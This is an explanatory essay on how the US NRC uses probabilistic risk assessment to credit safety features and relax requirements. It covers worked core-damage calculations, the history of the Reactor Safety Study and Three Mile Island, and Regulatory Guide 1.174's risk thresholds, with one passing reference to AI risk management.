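# Risk-informed nuclear regulation: how probabilistic risk assessment earns safety features regulatory credit, and whether AI risk estimates could do the same

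## What a reactor license requires and what a risk assessment calculates

In risk-informed regulation, a regulator weighs calculated accident risks together with traditional engineering requirements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has worked this way since the 1990s. The calculations come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences, estimates how often each occurs and what it leads to, and adds up the results. Regulators wrote the basic reactor rules without such models, and the first large PRA of US reactors, the Reactor Safety Study, appeared only in 1975. An owner who can show with a PRA that a requirement adds little safety can now ask the NRC to relax it.

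In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five industries, including nuclear power. They found that all five combine deterministic guarantees (the system must withstand certain events, however rare) with probabilistic assessment of the wider range of risks, and they recommend the same combination for advanced AI. Both parts have fairly exact meanings in reactor licensing.

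### What binds a plant

Except at some defense and Energy Department facilities, nobody in the United States may possess or operate a reactor without an NRC license. Most of the technical rules for power reactors are in Part 50 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (eCFR). Binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, orders and licenses, according to the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*. A license includes technical specifications, which govern, for example, how long equipment may stay out of service and how often staff must test it.

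All of this, as it applies to a particular plant, makes up that plant's licensing basis. The legal definition, in eCFR's *§ 54.3 Definitions*, includes the regulations, orders, license conditions, exemptions, technical specifications and the design information in the plant's safety analysis report. It also includes the owner's written commitments, even those made in a letter answering an NRC bulletin. Two plants of the same design can therefore have different obligations.

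An owner who wants to change the license itself applies for an amendment. The NRC judges the application by the considerations that govern a new license, so far as they fit. eCFR's *§ 50.92 Issuance of amendment* adds a test that mostly affects procedure. The NRC may find that a change involves "no significant hazards consideration" if it would not

- significantly raise the probability or consequences of an accident already evaluated,
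- create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or
- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

If the change fails that test, the agency must give notice of its proposed action before acting. None of the conditions includes a numerical threshold for "significant".

If a regulation itself prevents what the owner wants to do, the owner needs an exemption, which leaves the rule in force for everyone else. The exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with national defense and security. The NRC will consider one only under special circumstances. One is that applying the rule to this plant would not serve the rule's underlying purpose. Another is that complying would cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule.

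Regulatory guides describe methods that the NRC staff will accept for meeting the regulations, but an owner may use another method if it supports the findings the license needs. The most relevant guide here, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, says of regulatory guides that "compliance with them is not required". In practice, owners still have a reason to follow a guide, because they then know in advance what the staff will accept.

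Parts of these rules are being revised. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale within 18 months, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In July 2026 the NRC proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades.

### Designing against chosen accidents

In the deterministic approach, engineers postulate a set of design-basis accidents and show, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that the plant withstands each one. The classic example is a pipe break. Under the general design criteria in Part 50, loss-of-coolant accidents include a complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor coolant system, with water escaping from both ends. Engineers must analyze this accident regardless of how often pipes of that size actually break.

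Designers must then assume a further failure under the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to do its job even if any one of its components fails. For natural hazards, they start with the most severe event on record for the site and its surroundings, then add a margin because the records are short and imprecise. Analysts call an assumption conservative when it makes the calculated outcome worse than they expect. A bounding analysis is the extreme version. For example, it sets the probability of a human error to 1, whereas a conservative analysis uses a value that the true probability is unlikely to exceed.

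Equipment is safety-related if it must keep working during and after these accidents to hold the reactor coolant in, shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or prevent or limit releases that could reach people off site. Safety-related equipment must meet quality, testing and documentation requirements beyond ordinary industrial practice, known as special treatment. These requirements cost money, so owners care a good deal about which equipment is classified as safety-related.

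The detailed rules reflect two broader ideas, defense in depth and safety margin. Defense in depth means having several independent layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. A common example is the series of barriers around the radioactive material: the fuel's metal cladding, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment building. The term is central but loosely defined. NRC staff left its formal definition open in the 2013 glossary because it needed the Commission's approval, and listed several usages instead. Safety margin is the distance between the conditions expected in an accident and the limit at which a component or barrier fails. Containments have a large margin. Engineers design them for the pressures and temperatures of design-basis accidents and predict that they would fail only at significantly higher ones.

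For example, a hypothetical plant draws power from the grid and has two emergency diesel generators on site, either of which can run all the safety equipment alone. The design criterion for electric power requires the onsite supply to do its job without the grid and despite a single failure. Reviewers using the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* therefore check that the plant has enough power after the loss of the grid and one failure in its onsite system. This plant passes because if the grid and one diesel fail, the other diesel can carry the load.

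This approach has advantages. It needs no failure statistics, an outsider can check it, and its pessimism gives some protection against things nobody thought of. But the plant passes whether its diesels fail once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand, and the single-failure test does not cover the failure of both. The NRC has requirements for that case, a station blackout, but treats it separately from the design-basis accidents. A related gap appears in the introduction to the criteria, which lists matters for which the NRC had not yet suitably defined specific requirements. One is the simultaneous, nonrandom failure of redundant parts in the systems that shut a reactor down. That text was still in the regulations in June 2026.

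### Building a risk assessment

An analyst doing a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) asks what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* lays out the steps. The example below applies them to an invented plant small enough to work through by hand, and all of its numbers are illustrative.

The analyst begins with an initiating event, which disrupts normal operation and forces the plant to respond. At this plant, the event is a loss of offsite power, which has a frequency of 0.03 a year, or about once in 33 years.

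The analyst then draws an event tree, a branching diagram of what could follow. Each branch point stands for a system or human action that works or fails, and each path through the tree is an accident sequence. This tree has two branch points. The first is whether at least one diesel generator runs. The second, which matters only if neither runs, is whether the plant gets power back before the core overheats. The analyst puts the chance of not restoring power in time at 0.1.

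Analysts often use a fault tree to work out the probability at a branch point. The tree starts with a failure at the top, such as "no diesel power", and works down to basic events, for which failure data exist. For a real generator, those events would include failing to start and failing to keep running. This example replaces them with a single failure probability of 0.05 for each diesel. If the two failures were independent, the chance of losing both diesels would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025.

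They are not fully independent. A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant components from one shared cause, and the NRC glossary uses diesel generators as its example: bad fuel oil can stop both from starting. A plugged radiator can also disable both, though one may fail to start while the other starts and then quits. Suppose a shared cause takes out both diesels with probability 0.002. The chance of losing both is then roughly 0.0025 + 0.002 = 0.0045. (Adding the two slightly double-counts the cases where both happen, which is negligible at this size.)

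With that number the analyst can fill in the whole tree.

| After the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel runs | 0.03 × 0.9955 | 0.0299 | Core stays cool |
| Both diesels fail, power returns in time | 0.03 × 0.0045 × 0.9 | 1.2×10⁻⁴ | Core stays cool |
| Both diesels fail, power does not return in time | 0.03 × 0.0045 × 0.1 | 1.35×10⁻⁵ | Core damage |

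Only the last row matters here. Its frequency is 0.03 × (0.05² + 0.002) × 0.1 = 1.35×10⁻⁵ a year, or about once in 74,000 years of operation.

An analyst who forgot common-cause failures would have got 0.03 × 0.05² × 0.1 = 7.5×10⁻⁶, a little over half the right answer. The error gets much worse as redundancy grows. If the analyst added a third identical diesel and still assumed independent failures, the estimate would fall twentyfold, to about 3.8×10⁻⁷. But if the shared cause would disable all three, the true figure is about 6.4×10⁻⁶, only about half the frequency with two diesels. Adding more identical diesels can't reduce the frequency below the contribution from common-cause failures.

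A real PRA repeats this for many sequences. Computer codes reduce the results to minimal cutsets, the smallest combinations of failures that still cause the bad outcome. "Grid lost, both diesels failed, emergency pumps failed" is not minimal if the pumps run on diesel power, because losing the grid and both diesels would already stop them. Analysts also estimate the probability of human mistakes from factors such as training, procedures and the conditions staff would face. Because all the inputs are uncertain, analysts usually run the model with ranges of values, which produces a range of frequencies.

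The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. It is the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. The 1.35×10⁻⁵ covers only one kind of accident at this plant, and the full CDF would also include accidents caused by pipe breaks, fires and earthquakes. Core damage means that the core has overheated badly enough that its radioactive material could harm people off site if it escaped. A core can reach this point without melting, and any melting happens later.

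A Level 1 PRA estimates core damage frequency (CDF). The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes two further levels, each of which starts from the results of the one before. In Level 2, analysts model how the damaged core and the containment behave to estimate how often radioactive material escapes, how much, and how fast. In Level 3, they estimate injuries, cancers and contaminated land, which depend on the wind, the rain, the number of people nearby and how quickly they leave.

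The large early release frequency (LERF) is the estimated yearly frequency of large radioactive releases that happen before people nearby can be protected. If one in ten of the invented plant's blackout accidents caused an early containment failure and a large release, the sequence would add 1.35×10⁻⁶ a year to LERF.

Regulators ultimately care about people's health, but they work mostly with CDF and LERF. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC uses CDF as a stand-in for an individual's risk of later dying of cancer and LERF for the risk of early death. The NRC considers the uncertainties relatively small in Level 1 and largest in Level 3, so a rule based on CDF and LERF avoids the most uncertain part of the calculation.

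### What it means to credit a safety feature

Giving a safety feature credit means counting its expected effect in an analysis, so that the owner can use it to meet or relax a requirement. Suppose the invented plant buys a portable generator, and staff fail to get it connected and running one time in five. The diesels are more reliable, failing one time in twenty. But if the generator's failures are independent of theirs, crediting it multiplies the sequence frequency by 0.2, from 1.35×10⁻⁵ to 2.7×10⁻⁶ a year, which is a larger reduction than the third diesel would provide.

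The credit for the portable generator depends heavily on its being independent of the diesels. If it burns fuel from the same tank, and bad fuel is the shared cause of failure, it helps only when the diesels fail separately. The frequency is then 0.03 × (0.05² × 0.2 + 0.002) × 0.1 = 7.5×10⁻⁶, nearly three times the figure with full credit. Part 50 also requires a degree of independence. A backup source can count as an "alternate ac source" for station blackout only if it has minimal potential to fail together with the grid or the onsite emergency supply, is available in time, and has enough capacity and reliability.

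In the design-basis analysis, any equipment the owner relies on to perform those safety functions is safety-related by definition, so the portable generator gets no credit unless it qualifies for that status, at considerable expense. A PRA can give it partial credit as a machine that works four times out of five.

With the portable generator credited, each diesel's failure probability could rise from 0.05 to about 0.14 before the calculated frequency returned to 1.35×10⁻⁵, assuming the common-cause figure stayed the same (it probably wouldn't). On the arithmetic alone, the owner could let the diesels become nearly three times as likely to fail and call the plant as safe as before, which makes PRA both attractive to owners and dangerous. The NRC describes two ways to stay confident when estimates are uncertain: keep enough margin and defense in depth to cover the uncertainty, or make the PRA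 more certain so that a smaller margin gives the same confidence. An owner who uses a PRA to ask for relief is proposing to rely somewhat less on the first and more on the second. The NRC calls its decisions "risk-informed" because they combine PRA results with other factors, such as engineering design features, so the diesel arithmetic would not be enough to win the owner's case.

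## From the first reactor risk study to numerical safety goals, 1967 to 1986

For roughly the first 25 years of nuclear power, nobody could do this arithmetic convincingly for a real reactor, and regulators relied on distance and worst cases instead. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated US reactors before the NRC existed, set up a committee of outside experts on reactor safety. The committee, led by the physicist Edward Teller, wanted an empty zone around each reactor with a radius in miles of 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts). A 250-megawatt plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, needed 0.01 × √250,000, or 5 miles. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that the zones extended beyond the edge of even that very large site. The formula gave credit only for distance, so a reactor with excellent emergency cooling needed as much land as one of the same power with none.

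AEC analysts also studied the worst accidents that could happen. In a 1957 report, WASH-740, they estimated that a very large accident would kill 3,400 people and called its probability "exceedingly low", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Some of the experts they consulted refused to estimate the probability because doing so would imply that it could be known. When the AEC updated the report in 1965, reactors were larger and the consequences looked worse. It hired a contractor to estimate probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The lowest estimate implied that a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between catastrophes. AEC staff blamed the error on common-cause failures, the same problem as with the two diesels but on a larger scale, and the agency did not publish the update.

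### Farmer's limit line

Engineers wanted accident frequencies for a practical reason: the worst case is much the same for a good plant and a bad plant of equal size, so a designer can't use it to choose between improvements. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British reactor safety specialist, proposed a limit based on both the size of a radioactive release and its yearly frequency. On a graph of the two, Farmer's line slopes downward. An accident above the line happens too often for its size, and the designer has to make it rarer or smaller.

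The slope of such a line determines how much rarer a larger release must be. Suppose the line allows a release of 1,000 units once in 10,000 years. If a release ten times larger must be ten times rarer, the two add equally to the average yearly release. A steeper line requires large releases to be rarer than the average alone would justify, which is one way to write an aversion to disasters into a rule.

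A limit line can also be converted into a risk for one person. Beattie (1975) assumed that a reactor conformed to Farmer's line, calculated the highest risk to any member of the public, and suggested that it would be negligible. But analysts still have to add up the risks from all accidents. If they only check accidents against the line one at a time, they can split an accident that lies above it into ten variants that each lie below it, without making the plant any safer.

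### The Reactor Safety Study

The first study to do that for US power reactors came about partly because Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the unpublished update in 1970. The AEC refused but promised a new study. The agency's technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct it, though Hanauer had doubts: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" About 60 people worked on it over three years, and it cost about $4 million. The NRC published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its document number, WASH-1400.

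Rasmussen's team analyzed two plants in detail: Surry in Virginia, a pressurized-water reactor, and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a boiling-water reactor. They used event trees and fault trees in the way described above, then followed the releases through the weather and the surrounding population to deaths, injuries and property damage. Regulators' calculations were deliberately pessimistic, but the team aimed for realistic values throughout. They arrived at about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, or 5×10⁻⁵ a year. (A melt is a somewhat narrower outcome than the core damage that analysts count today.)

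The estimated frequency of core melts was higher than most people in the field had expected, but the estimated consequences of most melts were smaller. The ranking of accidents was perhaps more useful than the total. The complete break of the largest pipe, the centerpiece of design-basis analysis, contributed less than people had thought. Small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require the reactor to shut down) contributed more. The team also traced the largest contribution at the pressurized-water plant to a check-valve problem, which owners had corrected at the affected reactors by 1978.

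The trouble began with the executive summary, the only part most readers saw. It compared the risk from 100 reactors with that from fires, dam failures, air crashes and hurricanes, and concluded that the non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. It put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning.

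The graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident. The study disclosed this in a footnote, explaining that nobody had comparable figures for delayed deaths from the other hazards. But radiation kills mostly by causing cancer years later. CCNR's *All About Meltdowns* summarizes the study's worst case as 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years, so the graphs left out about 93 percent of that accident's deaths.

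The other difficulty was that the figure for motor vehicles came from a count of 55,791 actual deaths, while the figure for reactors came from a model of accidents that had never happened. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, sharpened the contrast in 1974 by telling Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice in poker, since poker odds can be calculated exactly from the deck.

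### What the Lewis committee accepted and rejected

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall held hearings on the study and complained to the NRC that the study's presentation gave a misleading impression of certainty. The agency appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both earlier critics and earlier defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely and to move faster. They rejected the charge that fault trees and event trees were fundamentally flawed, since the trees only implement logic. They objected to the study's data, statistics and presentation.

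Rasmussen's team had attached an uncertainty factor of 5 in either direction to its probabilities. Lewis and colleagues thought 5 was too small but declined to suggest another figure. They could not say whether the core-melt frequency was too high or too low, because the study had erred in both directions. Rasmussen's team had probably been too lenient about common-cause failures, but it had also given no credit for operators' ability to improvise. The staff at Browns Ferry in Alabama had improvised during a serious fire in 1975.

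Their most damaging example concerned the control rods that stop a boiling-water reactor. The team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail to go in. Tests gave about 10⁻⁴ for one rod. If the rods fail independently, the answer is (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred is of a kind that disables all the rods, the answer is 10⁻⁶. Having no good way to choose, the team treated these as a lower and an upper bound and took the geometric mean:

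√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is 5×10⁻⁷, which is 500 times larger. Neither bound was based on knowledge of how rods fail together, so the result depended almost entirely on the choice of average. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the reviewers wrote. They preferred to start from experience. One shutdown system had been found inoperable in 659 reactor-years, a rate of 1.5×10⁻³ a year. With monthly tests, such a fault would last about two weeks on average before being found, so the chance that the system would fail when needed was about 6×10⁻⁵. That is four to five times the study's estimate for the whole shutdown system, a much smaller gap than the rod calculation might suggest.

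Another dispute arose because the team reported the median of each distribution and some readers took it for the mean. Lewis and colleagues regarded this mainly as a matter of clear labeling, but it also bears on their complaint about error bands. The team mostly used log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. For a given median, a wider log-normal distribution has a higher mean, so an analyst who understates the uncertainty also understates the average frequency. If a factor of 5 each way covers the middle 90 percent of the distribution, a median of 5×10⁻⁵ goes with a mean of about 8×10⁻⁵. If the factor is really 10, the mean is about 1.3×10⁻⁴.

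The reviewers also objected to extending the results from two plants to a hundred. Peach Bottom, one of the two, had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated frequency of one kind of core melt tenfold, a feature many other reactors lacked in 1975. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded.

The reviewers disagreed about completeness. No analyst can list every accident sequence, so the practical issue is whether the missing ones add much risk. By 1978 large US commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record alone shows only that the frequency is probably not much above 1 in 300 per reactor-year, and the study's estimate was nearly 70 times lower. Some reviewers argued that if the study had missed a large risk, warning signs would have begun to appear, and that perhaps only Browns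 Ferry counted as one. They thought unidentified sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers, doubted that the method could give high confidence, for so complex a plant, that the frequency was well below the limit set by experience.

They advised the NRC to use PRA freely to set priorities for research and inspection, but to use it in licensing decisions only case by case, for subsystems with adequate failure data. In January 1979 the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute risk values. They still supported the method, but newspapers reported that the agency had disowned the whole study.

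### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, a pump failure stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not deliver water either. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then failed to close. Coolant drained out through the open valve while the control panel indicated that it was shut. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps that the core needed. Part of the core melted, though little radiation reached the public.

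This was a small loss-of-coolant accident made worse by human error. Rasmussen's team had identified both as important, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had criticized the NRC for not reflecting that in its research and regulatory priorities. The accident greatly improved the study's reputation. The NRC's researchers had already begun to fill the study's gaps and now had a strong reason to continue, so they started or expanded work on human error, fires and earthquakes. Reactor owners also took up the method, though they had a stake in the results. An industry program that began in 1981 aimed to head off new rules on severe accidents, and by 1984 its analysts had concluded that such accidents were extremely unlikely.

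The study had identified the right class of accident but not the sequence. Its model of Surry contained no path in which operators switched off equipment they needed because they misread an instrument, and Three Mile Island had a different manufacturer's design with different steam generators. In the diesel example above, the only human error is failing to restore power in time. At Three Mile Island, operators disabled working equipment, which is harder to model because a person might do so many wrong things. Identifying the right class was enough for setting research priorities, but a missing path makes the estimated total frequency too low by an unknown amount.

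Bartel is generous in also crediting the study with predicting that the damage would stay contained. The executive summary predicted that the containment would hold for a while after a melt and then fail, with molten fuel eventually eating through the concrete floor. At Three Mile Island the fuel never left the reactor vessel. The summary was right that a core melt need not be a public catastrophe, but the damage stopped earlier than predicted.

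Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis committee, said 40 years after the study that it had missed no important accident sequences. That is hard to reconcile with the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, which reported types of failure that people had recognized less well in 1975, including leaking seals on the reactor coolant pumps and dependencies between systems. The 1990 study also identified new ways to recover from an accident, and its estimated accident frequencies were somewhat lower overall.

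### The 1986 safety goals

Rasmussen's team had expressly left it to society to decide whether 5×10⁻⁵ was low enough, which even a perfect estimate could not settle. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission's recommendations led the NRC to state its safety philosophy explicitly. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes the resulting 1986 policy statement, which set two qualitative goals. The first was that nuclear plants should impose no significant additional risk on individuals. The second was that their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

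The commissioners turned these into two quantitative health objectives. A reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt death that people nearby already face from other accidents, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer.

Multiplying the percentages by yearly death rates gives each objective as an annual risk of death. The Reactor Safety Study puts an American's chance of dying in any accident at 1 in 1,600 a year, using 1969 data, and 0.1 percent of that is about 6×10⁻⁷. The NRC uses a slightly lower accident rate, 5×10⁻⁴, which makes the objective 5×10⁻⁷. About 1 American in 500 dies of cancer each year, or 2×10⁻³, so the cancer objective is 2×10⁻⁶.

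An owner would need a full Level 3 PRA, weather and evacuation included, to show that a plant meets these objectives. NRC staff therefore looked for limits that could stand in for them earlier in the calculation. The basic relation is simple:

individual risk = accident frequency × chance that the average person nearby dies if the accident happens

The early-death objective covers people living within a mile of the site. If the frequency of large early releases (LERF) is 10⁻⁵ a year, the plant meets this objective as long as the average person's chance of early death after such a release is below 5×10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁵, or 5 percent. The cancer objective covers people living within 10 miles. If the core damage frequency (CDF) is 10⁻⁴ a year, the chance of a later fatal cancer after core damage has to stay below 2×10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁴, or 2 percent. The staff took pessimistic values for both chances from an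 analysis of the Surry plant, assuming a large release that bypasses the containment, and both were below these limits.

| | Early death | Later death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk per year | 5×10⁻⁴ | 2×10⁻³ |
| Health objective (0.1 percent) | 5×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Stand-in limit per reactor-year | LERF of 10⁻⁵ | CDF of 10⁻⁴ |
| Chance of death given the accident | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Resulting individual risk | 3×10⁻⁷ | 4×10⁻⁷ |

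The chances of death are low partly because they are averages over everyone in the area, and the wind carries a release over only some of them. The cancer calculation has a fivefold margin and gives the containment no credit. White also lists a stricter staff target of 10⁻⁶ a year for large releases and a 0.1 limit on the chance that the containment fails after core damage. These are not quite consistent, because a CDF of 10⁻⁴ times 0.1 gives 10⁻⁵, which matches the LERF limit but is ten times the large-release target. All the stand-ins assume a large water-cooled reactor, so they can be far too strict for a very small one, which contains much less radioactive material.

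The choice of 0.1 percent was a judgment. The commissioners wanted living near a reactor to be of no special concern, and they noted that a plant could exceed the objective without creating a significant additional risk. Setting limits by comparison with existing risks already faced a standard objection. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, pointed out that inferring society's preferences from past risks assumes that people understood and accepted those risks, and that neither is generally true. The objection has less force against a limit of one-thousandth, which depends only on the added risk being small. But the objectives do not count harms such as contaminated land and the evacuation of towns. A hundred reactors that just met the CDF limit would have a core-damaging accident about once a century, and each plant could still satisfy both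 health objectives.

The goals were not legal requirements, but the NRC used them to inform decisions about rules and plants. The statistical problem that Lewis and colleagues had raised still applied. The Reactor Safety Study's median of 5×10⁻⁵ is half the CDF limit of 10⁻⁴. The mean is also below the limit with the team's own uncertainty factor of 5, but not with a factor of 10.

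## Regulatory Guide 1.174: small risk increases become acceptable, 1988 to 1998

The 1986 safety goals gave the NRC numbers to aim for, but checking a particular plant against them takes a PRA of that plant. On November 23, 1988, the agency issued Generic Letter 88-20, which asked owners to examine each of their plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. One reply was Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company's *Individual Plant Examination of the Perry Nuclear Power Plant* (1992), a Level 2 PRA. It covered only accidents that start inside the plant, from causes such as equipment failures and internal floods. Owners examined earthquakes and other external events separately. The NRC later drafted a comparison of the results by reactor and containment type.

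Meanwhile, NRC researchers completed the five-plant study mentioned earlier and summarized it in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150. The report covers core damage from internal causes, core damage from external causes at two of the plants, and containment performance. An early calculation for the study put Peach Bottom's CDF at 8.2×10⁻⁶ a year. That figure came mainly from blackouts like the one in the diesel example, and it depended heavily on the assumed probability of common-cause failures.

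In August 1995 the commissioners adopted a policy statement on PRA. They wanted the staff to use PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, alongside the deterministic approach and defense in depth. Of the benefits they expected, they put better safety decisions first, followed by more efficient use of the agency's resources and less unnecessary burden on owners. Staff were to use PRA to remove needless conservatism from existing requirements and, where appropriate, to justify new ones. Owners still had to comply with a rule until the NRC changed it.

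Relaxing a requirement is easier than adding one. To impose a new requirement on existing plants, the NRC has to justify it under its backfit rule, whereas an owner who wants relief can pick the requirement, do the analysis and apply. Owners will naturally pick requirements that matter little according to their PRAs, so a component whose importance a PRA understates is especially likely to turn up in a request. NRC staff tried to counter this in Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in July 1998. They expect an owner to use the same analysis to look for places where requirements should be stricter, and "not just to eliminate requirements the licensee sees as undesirable".

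### Five principles

Revision 3 of the guide, from January 2018, was still the latest on the NRC's list in April 2026. The five principles in it are nearly the same as in 1998. A proposed change to a plant's licensing basis should

1. meet current regulations, unless the owner is also asking for an exemption,
2. be consistent with defense in depth,
3. maintain sufficient safety margins,
4. increase risk by only a small amount, if at all, in keeping with the safety goals, and
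5. come with a plan for monitoring its effects.

Only the fourth principle depends mainly on PRA results, and the staff do not consider any single analysis sufficient. For safety margins, for example, the owner has to show that the plant still meets the applicable codes and standards. The owner also has to show that the plant still meets the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis, or propose new criteria that leave enough room for uncertainty in the analysis and data.

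Regulatory Guide 1.174 allows only small risk increases, though the NRC staff acknowledge in it that the rules could be more permissive. The NRC could guarantee adequate protection (the level of safety it must ensure regardless of cost) and let owners drop every other measure that costs more than its safety benefit justifies. The staff chose the stricter approach because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. A plant that normally runs at the edge of adequate protection would fall below it whenever someone discovered a problem that the PRA had missed. The staff therefore want plants to operate at a prudent margin above that level, and they give the CDF and LERF limits derived from the safety goals as an example of such a margin.

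This is a better argument than saying that small increases are harmless. It treats the gap between calculated and acceptable risk as protection against unknown problems, and an owner who asks for relief is asking to use up some of that protection.

### How large an increase is small

The staff sort requests by the calculated changes in core damage frequency (ΔCDF) and large early release frequency (ΔLERF). A request has to pass on both. All figures are per reactor per year.

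| Calculated change | ΔCDF | ΔLERF | How the staff treat the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | Below 0 | Below 0 | It satisfies the fourth principle |
| Very small increase (Region III) | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | They consider it without a calculation of total CDF or LERF |
| Small increase (Region II) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | They consider it only if total CDF is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
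| Larger increase (Region I) | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | They would not normally consider it |

If there are signs that a plant's total CDF is considerably above 10⁻⁴, or its total LERF considerably above 10⁻⁵, the staff want the owner to concentrate on reducing it, even when the increase is very small. Such signs include a high result from one of the plant examinations begun in 1988 and trouble in the plant's operating history.

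The staff also write that the lines between the table's regions are "intentionally blurry," and the review becomes more intensive the closer a result is to a boundary. An owner whose ΔCDF is slightly too high can argue that the change has benefits the PRA doesn't count, or that part of the calculation is pessimistic. The boundaries are firm only for changes that owners may approve themselves under an existing program. If such a change exceeds a limit, the owner has to bring it to the NRC.

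The NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), the notice that announced the guide, traces most of these limits to earlier sources. The total of 10⁻⁴ for CDF comes from a June 1990 Commission memorandum on applying the safety goals. For LERF, the staff started from NUREG-1150, in which the calculated risks for all five plants were well below the health objectives. They scaled those risks up until a plant would just meet the early-death objective, allowed for shutdown periods and some external events that the study had not analyzed, and arrived at about 10⁻⁵ for the plants closest to the objective.

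The ceilings on ΔCDF and ΔLERF come from a different source, a cutoff the NRC already used to decide which safety problems were worth analyzing as possible backfits. If fixing a problem would lower CDF by less than 10⁻⁵, the agency generally considered it too minor to pursue, provided the plant had a reasonable ability to contain an accident. The guide applies the same figure to increases, so an owner can request a change that raises CDF by less than 10⁻⁵.

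There is an obvious fairness to this, but it also makes increases hard to reverse. Suppose the NRC approves a change that adds 8×10⁻⁶ and later regrets it. By its own cutoff, the benefit of restoring the old requirement would be too small to justify the analysis. (The agency would have other grounds to act if the original estimate turned out to be wrong.)

The lenient treatment of very small increases came from public comments on the 1997 draft. The NRC received about 40 sets, many from utilities and reactor vendors. Some commenters argued that plants with a CDF above 10⁻⁴ should still be allowed small increases, and that the draft demanded too much work for trivial changes. The staff agreed and added the category, but kept the 10⁻⁴ limit, which commenters had called overly conservative. Commenters preferred to use the health objectives directly. The staff accept that in principle, but an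 owner who does so needs a Level 3 PRA and has to defend its extra assumptions.

### Testing the diesels less often

Suppose the owner of the invented two-diesel plant wants to test each diesel every two months instead of every month. Say that 0.04 of each diesel's failure probability of 0.05 comes from failures brought on by the start itself, and 0.01 from faults that develop while the machine stands idle. With monthly tests, an idle-time fault stays hidden for half a month on average. With tests every two months it stays hidden for a month, so its contribution doubles to 0.02 and the total rises to 0.06. The blackout sequence then has a frequency of

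0.03 × (0.06² + 0.002) × 0.1 = 1.68×10⁻⁵ a year

The old figure was 1.35×10⁻⁵, so ΔCDF is 3.3×10⁻⁶. That increase counts as small but not very small, so the owner must show that the plant's total CDF, from all causes, is below 10⁻⁴. If one blackout accident in ten leads to a large early release, ΔLERF is 3.3×10⁻⁷, and the owner must also show that total LERF is below 10⁻⁵.

Now suppose the plant already has the portable generator described earlier but has never included it in its PRA. Crediting the generator with a failure probability of 0.2 multiplies the blackout frequency by 0.2 both before and after the change, so it also multiplies the increase by 0.2.

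| Credit for the portable generator | ΔCDF | ΔLERF | What the owner must show about totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3×10⁻⁶ | 3.3×10⁻⁷ | CDF below 10⁻⁴, LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
| Fails one time in five | 6.6×10⁻⁷ | 6.6×10⁻⁸ | Normally nothing |
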